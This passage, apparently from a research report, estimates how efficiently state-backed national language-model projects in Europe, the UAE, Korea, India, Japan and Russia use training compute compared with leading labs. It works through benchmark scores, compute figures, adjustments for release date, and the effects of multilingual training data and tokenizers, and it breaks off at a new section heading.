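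Anthropic credits methods with more of the recent progress than the study does. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than just more compute. McCandlish also says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admits that it can't see their data. The study's estimates are too uncertain to test this claim, since its range for Anthropic runs from 0.2 to 380. If the compute figures it uses for Claude models are four times too high, the central factor of 8.7 should be about 35, assuming the slope stays the same.

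### Why one national model is not enough

The study does not estimate a separate developer effect for any national project. Any national models in the data fall into one of the three remaining groups, which also include private companies, universities and hobbyists. The small developers are therefore a poor stand-in for a national team, and the rough midpoint of the factors in the table doesn't show that such a team needs around ten times as much compute as a typical major developer.

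Many entries on the leaderboard are not separate pretraining efforts. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of its models to 211 base models, and they assigned each fine-tuned model the training token count of its base. So the baseline probably includes many small teams that adapted a model from Meta or Alibaba. Those teams' results are weak evidence of how well a small team pretrains a model from scratch.

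The study is more useful for showing how much models from the same developer differ. Among a major developer's models, the one at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th, after allowing for compute and period. That gap is wider than the 27-fold gap between the highest and lowest developer factors in the table. On the hardest level of MATH, the gap within developers is 186-fold.

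If the model effects follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 41-fold spread implies a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.3. A single model could then be 17 times more or less efficient than its developer's average. With *n* independent releases, the standard deviation of their average is 0.63/√*n*, so the margin shrinks as a developer releases more models. The table shows the 95% margins, which are calculated from the 41-fold spread and are not results in the paper.

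| Independent releases per developer | Margin for one developer's average | Gap that chance could produce between two equally efficient developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 55 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Suppose a national team's first model has a compute-equivalent gap of 10 against one model from a leading lab. That gap could be due to chance, because two equally good developers with one release each could plausibly differ by as much as 55. If each developer had released four models and the average gap were still 10, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Establishing a gap of 3 would take more than a dozen releases from each.

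These margins may be too wide for comparing flagship models. The 41-fold spread includes models built for special purposes, such as coding, which can do badly on a general test even if they are well made. It also includes errors in the compute figures, like the one for DeepSeek-V3. If the true spread among general-purpose models were 6.4-fold, half as wide on the logarithmic scale, the margin for a single release would be about 4 instead of 17. Nobody has published an estimate for flagship models alone.

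However, models released together are seldom independent. A project that publishes small, medium and large models together has usually trained them on similar data with the same design, so a bad data mixture would hurt all of them. If half of the variance in the model effects were common to one generation, testing four sizes from that generation would reduce the margin only from 17 to about 9, and adding more sizes could never bring it below 7. Fine-tuned variants of one base model add even less information about pretraining. A national project therefore learns more about its efficiency from a second generation of models than from more versions of the first.

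A second generation can also show whether the team is improving, which the study doesn't measure directly. Mertens and colleagues estimate one effect per developer for the whole period, so if a developer improves more than the field as a whole, the extra improvement ends up in the model effects. Some of the 41-fold spread may therefore be due to learning rather than luck. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet may be an example. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), they had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's in-house capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. An analyst who had seen only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have underestimated what Anthropic could soon do with a similar base model.

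Most governments can't pay for a dozen large training runs to measure their team's skill. A cheaper option is to publish the scores, token counts and compute of the smaller models that a team trains from scratch while preparing its main one. These results would be better evidence of the team's efficiency at small scale than at full size, but they would at least show whether a poor main model was typical of the team's work.

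## State-backed models compared at known compute

Droste and colleagues, the German team behind Soofi S, have produced the most useful data for comparing national models. They tested 16 base models in one evaluation harness, with identical prompts and settings. Four of the larger models come from state-backed projects: Soofi S, Apertus 70B, EuroLLM-22B and ALIA-40B. The comparison also includes models from Google and Alibaba, and Olmo 3 32B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit that publishes its training data and code.

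The table adds each model's training compute and the compute-equivalent gap between its developer and the Soofi S team. The gaps are calculated here from the formula given earlier, with the slope of 0.789 and no adjustment for release date. Droste and colleagues do not publish such gaps. A gap below 1 means the developer is more efficient than the Soofi S team.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | Gap to Soofi S |
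|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S (Germany) | 3.2bn | 26.7tn | 5.1 × 10²³ | 51.4% | 1 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70bn | 15tn | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 37.5% | 90 |
| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | 22.6bn | 4tn | 5.4 × 10²³ | 34.3% | 12 |
| ALIA-40B (Spain) | 40bn | 9.4tn | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 33.0% | 62 |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | 32bn | 5.5tn | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 47.4% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 27bn | 14tn | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 50.7% | 4.9 |
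| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 3bn | 36tn (assumed) | 6.5 × 10²³ | 60.3% | 0.4 |

The compute figure for Apertus comes from its developers, and the others are calculated with the six-operations formula. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports about 4 trillion training tokens, 3.6 trillion of them in the first of three phases. ALIA-40B comes from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text in 35 European languages and on code.

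The token count for Qwen3.5 is the least reliable number in the table because it is the one Alibaba reported for the earlier Qwen3. If Alibaba used more text for Qwen3.5, its developers are less efficient than they appear in the table. But they would have needed to use about 90 trillion tokens for their efficiency to fall to that of the Soofi S team.

### Soofi S and Apertus

The pair with the largest gap shows how the calculation works on real models. After correction for guessing, Soofi S's 51.4% becomes 46.0% and Apertus's 37.5% becomes 30.6%. The logits are −0.160 and −0.821, so *d* is 0.661. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.837, and 10^0.837 is 6.9. That would be the gap if both teams had used the same amount of compute. In fact the Apertus team used about 13 times as much, so the gap is 6.9 × 13.2, or about 90. (With the six-operations formula for both models, it is 85.)

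The size of the gap depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.467, which Mertens and colleagues estimated from the larger models of major developers, the gap grows to about 340. With 1.096, estimated from the smaller models, it shrinks to 53. The 95% range for the main slope gives a gap anywhere from 48 to 540. Apertus is a large model by the standards of that study and Soofi S is a medium-sized one, so no slope is obviously the right one to use, but none of them makes the gap small.

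Release dates can explain much more of the gap. Apertus came out in September 2025 and Soofi S about ten months later. If shared algorithmic progress doubles efficiency every year, the gap falls from 90-fold to about 50-fold. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the gap is about 20-fold, and at 50-fold a year, the top of the range in Ho's review, it is 3.5-fold. The rate of 3.4-fold a year best matches the slope of 0.789, which comes from the same regression, and leaves a gap of about 33-fold.

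Even a factor of 33 is larger than the factor of 27 between the most and least efficient of ten major developers in the full sample that Mertens and colleagues analysed. The Soofi S team is much closer to Alibaba, at a factor of about 2.5, than to the Apertus team. Soofi S scores about the same as Gemma 3 27B, for which Google used over four times as much compute, but adjusting for the 16 months between the two models would leave the teams about level. So it makes little sense to speak of a typical shortfall for national projects, at least in Europe, where the Soofi S team differs more from the Apertus team than from Google or Alibaba.

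Luck might explain some of this. The margin for two developers with one release each is 55, which is more than the gap of 33 but less than the gap of 90.

The regression also suggests that most of the gap comes from how well Soofi S did rather than how badly Apertus did. Its published coefficients predict that a small developer in late 2024 or early 2025 would score about 38% with Apertus's compute and 24% with Soofi S's. Apertus scored almost exactly as predicted, while Soofi S scored 27 points higher than predicted. Both models came later, so both should have beaten the prediction. After allowing for efficiency gains of 3.4 times a year, the Apertus team needed nearly three times as much compute as expected and the Soofi S team about a twelfth as much. This check is rough because the small developers in the study had the least compute of any group, which makes the prediction for a model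 as large as Apertus an extrapolation.

Soofi S also has a mixture-of-experts design, whereas Apertus is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had looked into mixture-of-experts designs but thought them too untested for the main run. In one of the estimates that Forethought cites, such designs have a sevenfold advantage for a training run of 10²² FLOP. Dividing 33 by 7 would leave a gap of about 5. But this would partly count the same improvement twice, because the spread of mixture-of-experts designs is one reason methods improved for everyone.

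### How the gap varies between tests

On other benchmarks, the gap between Soofi S and Apertus can be far larger or smaller than 90. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, Apertus scores 64.5% and Soofi S scores 64.1%. When the scores are this close, the gap is roughly the ratio of the two compute budgets, about 12, whatever the slope. On HumanEval, the coding test, Soofi S scores 73.8% and Apertus scores 30.2%, a gap of about 3,000 when calculated with the MMLU-Pro slope.

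The low figure is more informative. Apertus is not clearly ahead on any test that Droste and colleagues report, so the gap isn't much below 12 on any of them. Adjusting for ten months at 3.4 times a year lowers that minimum to a little over 4. The figure of 3,000 probably reflects how much code each team put in its training data, and a slope that doesn't suit coding tests, more than how well either team trains models in general.

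Scores can be wrong even when all the models are tested with the same harness. EuroLLM-22B gets only 25.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but 62.6% on a corrected German version. The other four open-source models in the same table each have English and German scores within four points of each other. A model shouldn't be so much worse at arithmetic in English, particularly as the EuroLLM team included GSM8K's training problems in the last two phases of pretraining. The harness most likely misread the format of its English answers. With the borrowed slope, the gap between the EuroLLM team and Ai2 is about 800 using the English scores and about 4 using the German ones.

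EuroLLM's MMLU-Pro score shows no such anomaly (34.3% in English, 33.4% in German), so the gaps based on it are safer.

### EuroLLM and ALIA against Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good baseline for the other two European models. It is also dense, a nonprofit built it, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how much compute any of the models used.

The EuroLLM team used about half as much compute as Ai2 and scored 13 points lower. The lower score alone would correspond to a factor of 6.7 in compute, but EuroLLM's lower compute use reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5. The Barcelona team used about twice as much compute as Ai2 and scored slightly lower than EuroLLM, so its gap is a factor of about 18. With the flat slope of 0.467, the two gaps would be factors of 13 and 77.

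Much of the difference between EuroLLM-22B and ALIA-40B disappears after adjusting for release dates. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The EuroLLM-22B report followed about three months later, which raises its gap with Olmo 3 to 4.7 times, assuming compute efficiency improves 3.4 times a year. ALIA-40B first appeared up to ten months before Olmo 3, which would lower its gap to about 6.5 times. On this evidence, the two teams are about equally efficient. Both teams also trained their models on about 35 languages, while MMLU-Pro is in English.

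EuroLLM-22B also makes a cleaner comparison with Soofi S than Apertus does. The two models' training compute differs by only about 6%, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well a method works at different scales. The gap is 12, or about 7 after adjusting for the five months between the models. The unadjusted figure still depends on the slope and could be anywhere from 6 to 65.

### The Emirati models

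The United Arab Emirates has funded several large models over a longer period than any European country has, and the developers have made unusually specific claims about the models' efficiency.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023 and said it improved on Meta's Llama 2 and came close to Google's PaLM 2 Large at a lower training cost. Its scores broadly support both comparisons, but it was less compute-efficient than Llama 2. Falcon scored about 70.5% on MMLU, compared with 68.9% for Llama 2 70B, and took 4.5 times as much compute to train. Adjusted for the difference in scores, the efficiency gap between the institute and Meta is a factor of about 3.5. Changing the slope to 0.467 lowers it only to 3, because the scores are so close.

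The claim about PaLM 2 is harder to check because Google did not publish the model's size. In 2023 the American broadcaster CNBC obtained leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which imply 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On those figures, Falcon did use about half as much compute, but PaLM 2 Large scored 78.3% on MMLU, and Google was still about twice as efficient.

K2-65B, from May 2024, is the model most often mentioned as an efficient state-backed project. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) say a team led from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built it with researchers at the American company Petuum and several American universities. They report that training it took about 35% fewer FLOP than training Llama 2 70B.

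The compute claim holds up. K2-65B has 65 billion parameters and the main stage of training used 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³. The reduction is 35%, or 32% if K2's second stage of 69 billion tokens is included. (Neither total includes the steps that the team threw away after two sharp rises in the loss.)

Liu and colleagues say that K2-65B "surpasses" the older LLaMA-65B but only "rivals" Llama 2 70B. They claim better results than Llama 2 in mathematics, coding and medicine, which the team emphasised in training. For instance, mathematics made up 40% of the text in the second stage and code 30%. If K2-65B and Llama 2 70B are level overall, Meta needed about one and a half times as much compute for the same result.

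But K2-65B came out ten months after Llama 2. If methods improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, the rate Patel and Han measured with public recipes, newer methods explain the whole saving and the two teams were equally efficient. If methods improved by a factor of 3.4 a year, the K2 team should have saved more than it did, which leaves a gap of about 1.9. K2-65B therefore showed that a team outside the leading labs could match a year-old leading open model with less compute, but not that the team was more skilled than Meta's.

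### K2-V2

The university's next large model is a better test because its developers compared it with several rivals and published scores for each stage of training. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 12.25 trillion tokens using 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure excludes four later stages of mid-training, in which the team used more specialised text, including many worked examples of reasoning.

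K2-V2 outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, as its report claims, but only on some tests. It scores 91.4% on MATH against Qwen's 58.5%, and also does far better on logic puzzles. It trails on MMLU, 75.2% to 86.1%, and on MMLU-Pro, 57.0% to 58.1%. For MATH, the team took the better result from two kinds of prompt, one of which has the model reason at length before answering. That prompt suits K2-V2, which had reasoning examples in its training data, so part of its lead reflects extra compute used on each answer.

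On MMLU-Pro, the closest comparison in date is again Olmo 3, which came out weeks earlier and scores 49.6% in the K2 team's report. K2-V2 scores higher but took almost five times as much pretraining compute, so the efficiency gap between its developers and Ai2 is a factor of about 1.9. The steepest slope raises that to 2.4, and the flattest leaves no gap. Given how much single models vary, the two teams could easily be equally efficient.

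Adjusting for date can reverse a comparison with an older rival. Llama 3.1 70B scores 53.8% and took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so K2-V2 is the better model and took less compute. The unadjusted gap is 0.54, which means that the K2 team was nearly twice as efficient as Meta. But Meta's model was 17 months older, and adjusting for a yearly efficiency gain of 3.4 times raises the K2 team's gap to about 3.

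These figures also depend on which stage of K2-V2 an analyst uses. Before mid-training it scored only 43.7% on MMLU-Pro, and the gap to Ai2 would have been 11. Mid-training raised the score as much as multiplying the pretraining compute by nearly six would. The third stage brought it to 59.8%, and the fourth lowered it to 57.0%. The final version is the fairest to use because Ai2 also put Olmo 3 through mid-training.

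K2-V2 is also the most revealing comparison for Apertus. Both are dense models with 70 billion parameters, trained with similar compute and released about three months apart, so this comparison avoids most of the complications of comparing Apertus with Soofi S. K2-V2 scores almost 20 points higher after adjustment and about 17 points higher before it.

The two scores come from different evaluation harnesses, which affects the comparison somewhat. Olmo 3 gets 49.6% in the K2 report and 47.4% in the one by Droste and colleagues, a difference equivalent to a compute factor of 1.3. (For rivals' models, the K2 team used the best score it could find or reproduce.) After adjusting for this difference and for three months of progress, the Apertus team trails K2-V2, another state-backed project of the same size, by a compute factor of about 10. Most of this gap arose in mid-training. Before that stage,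 K2-V2 was only about six points ahead of the finished Apertus, equivalent to an unadjusted compute factor of 3.

### South Korea, India and Japan

K-EXAONE is LG's entry in South Korea's national model programme. It is almost the same size as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 23 billion active parameters against 22 billion. LG used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of what Alibaba used. LG reports that K-EXAONE and the July 2025 version of the Qwen model both score about 84% on MMLU-Pro. If so, the gap is 0.3, and LG was about three times as efficient as Alibaba. K-EXAONE came out five months later, but LG was still almost twice as efficient after an adjustment for efficiency gains of 3.4 times a year.

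This is the strongest result for any state-backed model with known compute, though there are reasons for caution. Both models are finished reasoning models, and the compute totals exclude later training and the compute used to generate long answers. Scores in the mid-80s also make it hard to tell two models apart, and each further point in that range corresponds to about 25% more compute.

The result for India's Sarvam 105B depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It has 10.3 billion active parameters and took 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer reports about 82% on MMLU-Pro, roughly the same as two Chinese models from 2025, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. GLM-4.5-Air is almost the same size as Sarvam 105B but took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Z.ai trained it on the 23 trillion tokens it reported for the GLM-4.5 series. On that estimate, Sarvam's developers were more than twice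 as efficient as Z.ai, but about level after adjusting for date. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has only 3 billion active parameters and took 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Sarvam's developers used 2.7 times as much compute as Alibaba, or about 5 times as much after adjusting for date.

The table lists these comparisons.

| State-backed model | Rival | Compute relative to rival | Gap before adjusting for date | Months after rival | Gap at 3.4 times a year |
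|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| K2-65B | Llama 2 70B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 10 | 1.9 |
| K2-V2 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 17 | 3.1 |
| K2-V2 | Olmo 3 32B | 4.9 | 1.9 | under 1 | 1.9 |
| K-EXAONE | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.45 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6 | 5.1 |

Most of the adjusted gaps are between 1 and 5, well below those of Apertus and, before adjustment, ALIA. This is partly because developers choose which rivals to include in their results and have little reason to include one that makes their own model look wasteful. The Korean and Indian scores also come from the models' own developers, whereas the European models' scores come from a competitor.

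Japan's LLM-jp-3 172B has a published token count, but no available comparison allows an efficiency gap to be calculated. The National Institute of Informatics, which led the project, reported that the model beat GPT-3.5 on tests made up mainly of Japanese tasks. OpenAI has never published the training compute for GPT-3.5, so the Japanese total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be more or less than OpenAI used. The Japanese team trained a very large model on relatively little text, about 12 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla study found that about 20 makes the best use of a given amount of compute, so the team probably lost some efficiency by departing from a published rule.

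### Scores without compute

For Russia's GigaChat 2 MAX, the model's own compute is unknown. Clark distrusted its coding score but found its result on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, more believable. GigaChat 2 MAX came sixth on MERA with 0.67, behind models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Clark concluded from the whole GigaChat family's scores that Russia would not be competitive at the frontier. That may be right, but without compute figures the scores don't show how efficiently the models were trained.

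The later open GigaChat models allow a rough estimate. According to their developers, the base version of GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 68.0% on MMLU-Pro and the base version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.4%. If GigaChat 3.1 took the same 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the preview of version 3, slightly less than DeepSeek's 3.3 × 10²⁴, the gap is 0.56, an apparent advantage for GigaChat. But the Russian model came out at least a year later, after DeepSeek had published its methods in detail. Adjusting for one year of progress at 3.4 times a year raises the gap to about 1.9, and any extra training between the preview and version 3.1 would make it larger.

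## How the mix of languages affects the comparison

The gaps calculated for the European models all come from MMLU-Pro in English, although serving other languages is one of the main reasons for building these models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on text that was 7.2% German in the first phase of pretraining and 15.3% in the second, or about 9% overall. Part of the 90-fold gap between the two teams could therefore reflect their choice of which languages to serve.

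### Compute spent on other languages

If training on text in other languages doesn't improve an English score, only 60% of Apertus's compute should count, compared with 91% of Soofi S's. That lowers the gap from a factor of 90 to about 59.

This kind of dilution can't explain why Apertus scored ten points lower than Olmo 3 on MMLU-Pro. English text and code made up 60 per cent of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens, or 9 trillion, while Olmo 3 trained on only 5.5 trillion tokens in all. Apertus also has more than twice as many parameters, which gave it more capacity to learn from that data.

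Some experimental evidence supports counting tokens this way. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30 languages and varied the share of English. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages hardly changed until English passed about 40% of the text, and then it rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the loss on those languages did not rise even with English at 60%. Performance in a language depended much more on the amount of training text in that language than on the rest of the mix. All four researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had a stake in the result.

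### Sharing one model between languages

Languages also share a model's limited parameters, so adding languages can make the model worse at the ones it already had. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Transfer between languages has the opposite effect, as when Spanish text makes a model better at Portuguese.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to estimate how the number of languages affects a model's loss. In their formula, the part of the loss due to limited capacity grows with the number of languages *K* as *K*^0.11, while the part due to limited data shrinks as *K*^−0.04. Adding languages means a developer needs a bigger model but less text in each language. To serve *r* times as many languages equally well, a developer needs about *r*^0.97 times as much compute. For four times as many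 languages, the model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. This takes 3.8 times the compute, only slightly less than the four times needed to train four separate models.

Taken literally, the formula implies that Apertus would need about 1,400 times as much compute as a model for one language. That is far too high, because the formula assumes the same amount of text for every language, and Apertus was trained on far more English than any other language.

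Adding other languages to the training data barely worsens a model's English if English keeps its share. Foroutan and colleagues held English at 40% of 100 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, a 3-billion-parameter model had an English loss of 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. When the team gave rare languages extra weight, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

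Tests for Apertus allow a rough conversion of that rise into compute. In a model of the same size, the design changes that Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit with the 30–40% saving lowered the loss from 1.906 to 1.843. On that basis, offsetting a rise of 0.032 would take about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute. Together with dilution, this would reduce the gap between Apertus and Soofi S to around 50.

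Adding languages also hurts some model designs more than others. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 64 models with up to 590 million active parameters. With the same amount of text per language, going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in dense models, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. The extra experts give the languages more parameters to share. Apertus is dense and Soofi S has 128 experts, so each added language probably raised the loss more in Apertus. But this increase shrinks as models grow, and Apertus has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest dense model in these experiments.

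The languages a project targets also affect how much compute it needs. For one model that went from 50 languages to 200, Dag and colleagues found that restoring the original average loss took 1.92 times the compute, and the model was still worse than before on 32 of the 50 original languages. Restoring all 50 took up to 2.32 times the compute. An average over many languages can therefore hide worse performance on the language a government cares about most.

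### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Training compute rises with the number of tokens, so the same content takes more FLOP in a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Ovcharov (2026) ran translations of the same text through six tokenizers in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, German 1.76, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1.

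Tokens per word is a slightly unfair measure, because one German compound can correspond to several English words. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares whole sentences with their English translations instead. Shan, a language of Myanmar, had the worst result, needing 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Differences within Europe are much smaller. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites an earlier finding that even closely related European languages can take about 50% more tokens than English.

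None of this adds to the dilution calculated above, since the 40% share for Apertus is already a share of tokens. But the other languages make up a smaller share of the text than of the tokens. If they needed twice as many tokens per word on average, they would make up only a quarter of the words in Apertus's training data.

A team has some control over how many tokens its language needs, because it can choose the tokenizer. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 with Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer. The Apertus team compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose one from the French company Mistral, partly because its token counts varied least between languages. A project that adapts a foreign model has less freedom. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that the original developer fixes the tokenizer's vocabulary when training the model,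 and that users can't reduce the number of tokens per word without changing the model.

### How far better text lowers the cost

DatologyAI argues that the curse of multilinguality comes mostly from poor-quality text. The company sells data curation (selecting and improving training text), so it profits if developers believe this. Its UberWeb study, *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, covers 13 languages besides English.

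The most convincing part is a set of controlled experiments in which DatologyAI trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language, and changed only the data. The baseline was a random sample of public collections that other groups had already filtered. Curating the English half alone raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9% of their original value, with gains in every language except Bengali. Curating both halves raised them by 16.9%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores, but only by 1.2%. Languages that resemble English, such as German and Spanish, gained more from better English text than Hindi and Arabic did.

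For Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, adding translations of randomly chosen English documents barely improved scores. Translations of high-quality documents raised scores by 5.1%, but they were still well below those from full curation.

DatologyAI then trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The 13 languages made up only 7.75% of the text, or about 6 billion tokens per language. The study reports that these models match strong open rivals with 4 to 10 times less training compute, measured in FLOP. For example, the smaller model did better overall than LFM2.5-1.2B, from the American company Liquid AI, which was trained with about 11 times as much compute. The result is less clear in individual languages. In Spanish, the Liquid AI model is ahead on MMLU (50% to 46%) and on ARC, a set of school science questions (66% to 63%), but behind on Belebele, a reading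 test (54% to 62%).

A good deal of the saving probably also comes from the difference in how much text the models were trained on relative to their size. LFM2.5-1.2B was trained on about 24,000 tokens per parameter, and DatologyAI's smaller model on about 330. Developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text because they are cheap to run afterwards. But at 24,000 tokens per parameter, each further token improves a model very little, so LFM2.5-1.2B would look wasteful in FLOP even if its text were just as good as DatologyAI's.

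If 8% of the tokens is enough to serve 13 languages well, a project that uses 40% of its tokens for other languages may be using more than it needs. But all 13 have billions of tokens of text on the web, which most of Apertus's 1,811 languages do not.

Soofi S offers some independent support. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on text in which languages other than English made up 5% of the total. Soofi S, trained on more German, averages 4.6 points higher on the German tests and 0.6 points higher on the English ones. Droste and colleagues also changed other parts of the mixture, so the extra German may have slightly lowered the English scores while those changes raised them.

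### The same models in English and German

Changing the language of the tests can reverse a ranking. On the English average reported by Droste and colleagues, Olmo 3 scores 75.8 and Apertus 71.1. On the German average, Apertus scores 79.4 and Olmo 3 scores 74.7. (The two averages cover different sets of tests, so a model's German score can't be compared with its own English one.)

The reversal comes mostly from tests of everyday language and common sense. On the German version of HellaSwag, Apertus scores 68.6% and Olmo 3 scores 38.5%. Olmo 3 stays ahead on German mathematics, coding and MMLU-Pro. Apertus seems to handle the language better, but Olmo 3 is better at solving problems, even in German.

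MMLU-Pro exists in both languages, which allows a direct comparison of compute efficiency. The gaps to Ai2, the developer of Olmo 3, are calculated with the earlier formula, using the English slope of 0.789 and no adjustment for release date.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, English | MMLU-Pro, German | Gap to Ai2 in English | Gap to Ai2 in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 47.4% | 38.0% | 1 | 1 |
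| Soofi S | 51.4% | 49.4% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 34.3% | 33.4% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| ALIA-40B | 33.0% | 29.4% | 18 | 9 |
| Apertus 70B | 37.5% | 34.0% | 26 | 12 |

Testing in German instead of English cuts the three broadly multilingual models' compute gaps with Olmo 3 by a factor of two to three. This puts the EuroLLM team level with Ai2, but the Apertus team would still need 12 times as much compute. Ai2 built Olmo 3 mainly for English, so the comparison favors Ai2 in English and the European teams in German. A fair allowance for language probably lies between the two results, though neither accounts for the other 1,800 or so languages Apertus covers. The German test also widens Apertus's gap with Soofi S, from a factor of 90 to about 120.

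### Possible corrections

Correcting for language by counting only the tokens in the language of the test ignores transfer from other languages, which can give absurd results. DatologyAI estimates that India's Sarvam-1 was trained on about 200 billion tokens of Hindi, against 6 billion for its own models, which it says can match Sarvam-1 in the languages Sarvam-1 specialises in. Counting only Hindi tokens would make DatologyAI look 33 times as efficient, but the study's figures give its 8-billion-parameter model and Sarvam-1 the same total compute, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The Hindi count is also uncertain, because it assumes that Sarvam-1 was trained on 2 trillion tokens in all, while the compute figure assumes 4 trillion.

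A more careful version would count text in other languages at a discount, as the formula in *ATLAS* does. The right discount is hard to find. *ATLAS* estimates transfer for 1,444 pairings of languages and finds that one language can help another a great deal without getting much help in return. An analyst would need a separate set of discounts for each model's mix of languages, and the published ones come from models far smaller than Apertus.

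Another option is to average a model's scores across languages, weighted by each language's share of the training text. Each developer's choice of training text would then set the weights for its own model, and a model trained almost entirely on English would be scored almost entirely on English. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which predicts the combined loss of multilingual models, uses importance weights that an analyst can set independently of the mixture, for example by how much text exists in each language. All models are then scored with the same weights, but the choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher. Apertus leads Olmo 3 by 4.7 points in German and trails by 4.7 in English, so its average across the two languages is higher only if German gets more than half the weight.

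Testing in the project's own language comes closest to measuring what the government is paying for. But most available tests are translated from English, so they can contain translation errors, and their subject matter was chosen for English speakers. Differences between the translations may also explain some of the difference in scores between languages. DatologyAI, for example, had no Japanese version of ARC, and it took the Korean, Portuguese, Hindi and Bengali versions from different sources than the rest.

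National models can compare more favorably on local tests. INCLUDE collects regional exam questions in 44 languages, and its German part covers subjects such as the driving test. Soofi S ties with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B on the German part at 61.2%, although it trails by nine points on the English MMLU-Pro. Apertus beats Olmo 3 by 50.4% to 48.2%, but it used over six times as much compute, so its developers are still behind Ai2 in compute efficiency by a factor of about 4. This estimate again uses the borrowed slope and assumes four options per question.

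Most of Apertus's languages have no benchmarks to test them with. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used benchmarks covering 94 languages, about 5% of those in the training data. Compute used on the other 95% counts toward the model's total in every comparison but can't raise its score.

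## How data quality, data law and distillation affect the comparison

One experiment suggests that the Apertus team's shortfall doesn't come mainly from its model design or its optimiser, the rule that turns each error into a correction. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained small models on the text Ai2 had used for the first 20,000 steps of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Their models reached the same loss as Ai2's with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion, so the Swiss recipe was 1.4 to 1.9 times as efficient as the American one on identical data. Yet the finished Apertus has a 26-fold gap to Olmo 3 on the English MMLU-Pro, and a 12-fold gap even in German. Ai2 has improved its recipe since OLMo 2, and 20,000 steps is only the start of a run, but the training text is still the obvious place to look for the rest of the gap.

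### The same model trained on different text

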